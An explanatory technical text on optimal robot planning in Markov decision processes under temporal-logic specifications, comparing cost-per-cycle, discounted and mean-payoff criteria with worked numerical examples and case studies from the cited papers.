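Under the second criterion, the robot earns the credit λ only when it reaches the goal. With the short route as the current policy, λ is 12, and a step of waiting costs 1 and earns nothing. Under the first criterion λ is 3 per step, so the same wait costs 1 and earns 3.

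Ding and Smith derive their equation by treating a whole cycle as one step of a smaller process. Its states are the places where a cycle can end, its transition probabilities describe where the next cycle ends, and its costs are the expected costs of a complete cycle. A policy's cost per cycle in the original environment is therefore its cost per step in the smaller process. Planning with the smaller process alone would be impractical, because the choices made throughout a cycle jointly determine one transition, and the planner would have to compare all policies. The equation above separates these choices, so the planner can improve the action in each state independently.

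### Policy iteration inside a component

The full algorithm combines this equation with the product:

1. Build the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton, and find the largest accepting end components that the robot can reach.
2. For each component, find a policy that reaches it with the highest satisfaction probability.
3. Inside the component, start with a policy that keeps returning to both π and an accepting state. Solve a system of linear equations for its λ and h.
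4. In each state, switch to an action that lowers the right-hand side of the equation, provided that the new policy still keeps returning to an accepting state. Repeat until nothing improves.
5. Choose the component with the lowest cost per cycle.

If every improvement in step 4 would stop the robot from returning to an accepting state, the algorithm returns the current policy and labels it "not optimal". This happens when the specification contains a second recurring goal that the robot can postpone. Suppose the robot must visit both its charger and an archive infinitely often, and π is the charger. A direct round costs 12, and a detour to the archive adds 20. If the starting policy makes the detour in every round, it costs 32 per cycle. Skipping the archive would lower the cost but violate the specification, so the algorithm stops at 32. Making the detour in every nth round would reduce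 the average cost per cycle to 12 + 20/n, and making it in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would reduce it to 12 in the limit. Measuring cost per cycle therefore prevents the robot from postponing π, but not other recurring goals.

Ding and Smith prove that their algorithm is optimal for specifications that prescribe a fixed order of visits. If the robot must go to the archive between any two visits to the charger, every cycle includes the detour, so the robot cannot postpone it. The algorithm is also optimal inside any component where every memoryless policy settles in a single set of recurring states. In *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Svoreňová, Černá and Belta (2013) describe the existing solutions to the general problem as suboptimal and present one that they claim is optimal. In the example with the archive, any policy that achieves a cost of 12 needs unbounded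 memory.

A separate weakness of step 5 is that it assumes one component is enough to achieve the highest satisfaction probability. Suppose a one-way gate sends the robot to the north yard or the south yard with probability 0.5 each, and a patrol costs 10 per cycle in the north and 30 in the south. The robot satisfies the specification in both yards, so the best expected cost per cycle is 20. Ding and Smith's formula gives 10, because it takes the minimum over the components.

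### Patrols on a map

The 2011 report describes a test of the method on a robot that had to collect an item at one place and deliver it to another before collecting the next. The environment had 10 states and the product had 31. From one starting policy, the algorithm reduced the cost between pickups from 330 to 62.4. Both policies satisfy the specification with probability 1, so comparing satisfaction probabilities alone would not reveal that one has about five times the cost of the other.

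In the first of the two later case studies, a robot moved between 74 points and looked for events, which were most likely in two opposite corners. The best policy cost 15.737 per observed event, and ten simulated runs of 300 steps averaged 15.86. Under this policy, the robot goes to one of these corners and then moves back and forth between it and a neighbouring point forever. This gives the lowest cost per event while still observing events infinitely often, but a designer who wanted the robot to watch the whole map would have to name the other places in ψ.

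The second case study extended the delivery task to two destinations, which the robot learned only after picking up an item. The product had 37,269 states and its accepting component had 1,980. The algorithm found an optimal policy, with a cost of 269.48 between pickups, in 14 iterations, and the whole study took about 20 minutes on a laptop. Ding and Smith did not compare these costs with any other planning method's, so the studies mainly show that the computation is feasible, not how much it lowers the cost.

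### Expected visits as variables

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, return to discounted reward because an average ignores what the robot does early in its mission. They make the specification a hard constraint and maximise a separate reward subject to it. Their main tool is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less:

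y(s, a) = the sum over t of γ^t · Pr[ the robot is in s and chooses a at step t ]

When the robot in the building with the sticking door goes to the vault and stays there, its measure at γ = 0.9 is 1.10 for *go* at the dock and 8.90 for *stay* at the vault. These add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If each step that ends at the vault earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.9 for *go* at the dock and 1 for *stay* at the vault. The discounted return is then 0.9 · 1.10 + 1 · 8.90 = 9.89.

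A set of non-negative numbers y(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it balances in every state:

Sum over a of y(s, a) = [1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0] + γ · (sum over s′ and a′ of y(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s))

The left side is the flow out of the state and the right side is the flow into it. The balance conditions and the return are linear in y, so the planner can find the best policy with a linear programme, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in s.

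This measure cannot express the specification because γ gives late events almost no weight. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore add a second, undiscounted measure, x(s, a), on the product with the goal state of Hahn and colleagues. It is the expected number of visits before the run reaches the goal, and the flow into the goal must be 1. Any ζ between 0 and 1 works because the specification must hold with certainty.

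The two measures must also describe the same policy, so the share of each action in each state must be the same in x and y. This condition involves ratios and is not linear. Kalagarla and colleagues avoid it by adding a yes-or-no variable for every state and action of the product. The variable can be "yes" for at most one action per state, and both measures must be 0 for all other actions. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which is usually much harder to solve than an ordinary linear programme.

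They tested it on Bozkurt and colleagues' task of checking on a baby. On a grid of 20 cells, the product had 1,140 states and the programme took less than 10 minutes. On a grid of 100 cells, it took 46 seconds when the reward at the baby's location was 10. Raising only that reward to 50 increased the time to 5,092 seconds, so the planner's running time can't be predicted well from the size of the problem.

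### A coin toss that meets the requirement

Kalagarla and colleagues require a satisfaction probability of 1 and leave lower requirements to future work. Under a lower requirement, such as 0.9, failing runs can also reach the goal state, so the flow into that state no longer reliably measures the satisfaction probability. The planner has to measure the flow into accepting end components instead. The best policy may also have to be randomized.

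Suppose one policy is worth 10 and always satisfies the specification, while another is worth 16 and satisfies it half the time. If the robot follows the first with probability w and the second otherwise, it meets a requirement of 0.9 when

w + 0.5 · (1 − w) ≥ 0.9

which means w must be at least 0.8. The best mixture is worth 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 16 = 11.2. Without the coin toss, only the first policy is acceptable and the robot gets 10. Each percentage point taken off the requirement, down to 50 per cent, adds 0.12 to the reward.

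Whether this mixture is a sensible way to meet a safety requirement depends on whether the requirement applies to a fleet or a single robot. In a fleet of 100 robots, about 80 act safely and 20 take a risk, and about 90 satisfy the specification. For a single robot, the probability of 0.9 holds only before the coin toss. Once the coin has selected the risky policy, the robot continues even though its probability of satisfying the specification is now known to be 0.5. A designer who objects to this can require a deterministic policy and accept the lower reward.

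Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, explicitly bound the probability of violation, which they note requires randomisation. They minimise the average cost per step rather than a discounted sum because they care about long-term behaviour and it is unclear how to choose the discount factor γ for a given task. Their planner uses two coupled linear programmes, one for the route to an accepting component and one for the behaviour inside it, and balances their costs. They report better results than with round-robin policies, which cycle through the available actions inside the component and so guarantee the specification but not a low cost.

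However, their problem statement divides cost by the number of steps. If waiting adds little cost, a patrol robot can again lower its average cost by visiting less often while still meeting the probability bound.

### A best value that no policy attains

With discounted reward, delay can leave the problem without any optimal policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at its workbench until it leaves for a goal that it must eventually reach, and nothing afterwards. It can reach the goal with certainty whenever it leaves. At γ = 0.9, leaving after k steps is worth

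1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(k−1) = 10 · (1 − 0.9^k)

| Steps before leaving | Discounted reward | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 1 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 1 |
| 100 | 9.9997 | 1 |
| Never leaves | 10 | 0 |

Each further step of delay adds a little reward and leaves the satisfaction probability at 1. The value approaches 10, but the only policy that attains 10 violates the specification. Leaving at random does not help, because a smaller positive probability of leaving is always better. A robot that leaves with probability 0.01 at each step gets 9.08, and one that leaves with probability 0.001 gets 9.90.

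Unbounded memory solves the corresponding problem under mean payoff but does not help here, because a departure at step k loses 10 · 0.9^k, which is small but never zero.

Kalagarla and colleagues avoid the difficulty by considering only deterministic policies that are memoryless on the product. There are finitely many of these, so if any satisfy the specification, one of those has the highest reward. But this guarantees an optimum only within the class. In the example, such a policy must either stay at the workbench forever or leave at once, and only the second satisfies the specification. The programme would therefore return a policy worth 0 as the optimum, although a robot that can count to 50 gets 9.95. Kalagarla and colleagues justify their restriction with a theorem that memoryless policies on the product are enough to maximise satisfaction probability, but the theorem does not cover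 the reward available to policies with more memory.

A deadline is a better remedy if the designer can name one. "Leave within 20 steps" is a safety condition, and its automaton gives the robot the counter it needs. The best policy then leaves at the last permitted moment and earns 8.78. A bonus for leaving is less useful, because the robot leaves immediately if the bonus is above 10 and stays forever if it is below 10.

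The same effect can make a satisfaction constraint almost irrelevant to the reward. In a communicating environment with an absolute liveness specification, the robot can ignore the specification for the first 100 steps and pursue only the specification from then on. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 to the discounted return. The constraint limits early behaviour only when some early action has permanent consequences, such as crossing the icy ramp. A designer who wants the robot to keep both working and patrolling has to use a criterion that still counts late steps, such as mean payoff or cost per cycle.

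### Learning under a constraint

Planning methods need the transition probabilities, whereas later work learns from experience instead. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) puts satisfaction probability first and cost second, as Ding and Smith do. Its objective includes the cost of reaching the accepting components as well as the long-run cost inside them, and it weights each component's cost by the probability of ending up there, given success. For the gate between the two yards, this gives the correct value of 20. The analysis bounds how far the learned policy's probability of reaching an accepting component can fall below the best one. By the theorem of Yang and colleagues, a learner can guarantee such a bound after a fixed number of samples only if the designer supplies further information about the environment.

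*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) also treats the formula as a constraint on policy optimisation, and combines this with a replay technique. In the lexicographic method that Kazemi and colleagues published in 2026, the penalty for unanswered calls acts partly as a cost per cycle, because the robot incurs it for every step it delays a visit after a call.

### When every policy fails

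A required probability is of no use if the best achievable probability is 0. Suppose a robot must patrol two halls forever and never enter a restricted yard between them. It can cross by a bridge, where it slips into the yard on 1 per cent of crossings, or by a staircase, where it slips on 10 per cent. If it keeps crossing, it will almost surely slip eventually by either route, and if it stops, it fails to patrol both halls. All policies therefore have satisfaction probability 0, so neither a probability bound nor a lexicographic objective can distinguish the bridge from the staircase based on the specification alone.

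Guo and Zavlanos treat the task as a soft constraint in such cases. No accepting end component exists, because every patrol includes an action that may lead out of it. They therefore use strongly connected components, in which every state has a path to every other but an action may also have outcomes outside the component. Within such a component, their planner minimises how often the robot enters bad states. They also let the robot recover from a bad state and continue the task, which would otherwise have failed permanently.

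This replaces "never" with "as rarely as possible", and the meaning of "rarely" again depends on whether slips are counted per step or per crossing. The robot averages 0.01 slips per crossing by the bridge and 0.1 by the staircase. If a crossing takes 10 steps by the bridge and 4 by the staircase, these rates become 0.001 and 0.025 slips per step. Waiting for 90 steps before each bridge crossing lowers the bridge's rate per step to 0.0001, but waiting doesn't change the number of slips per crossing on either route.
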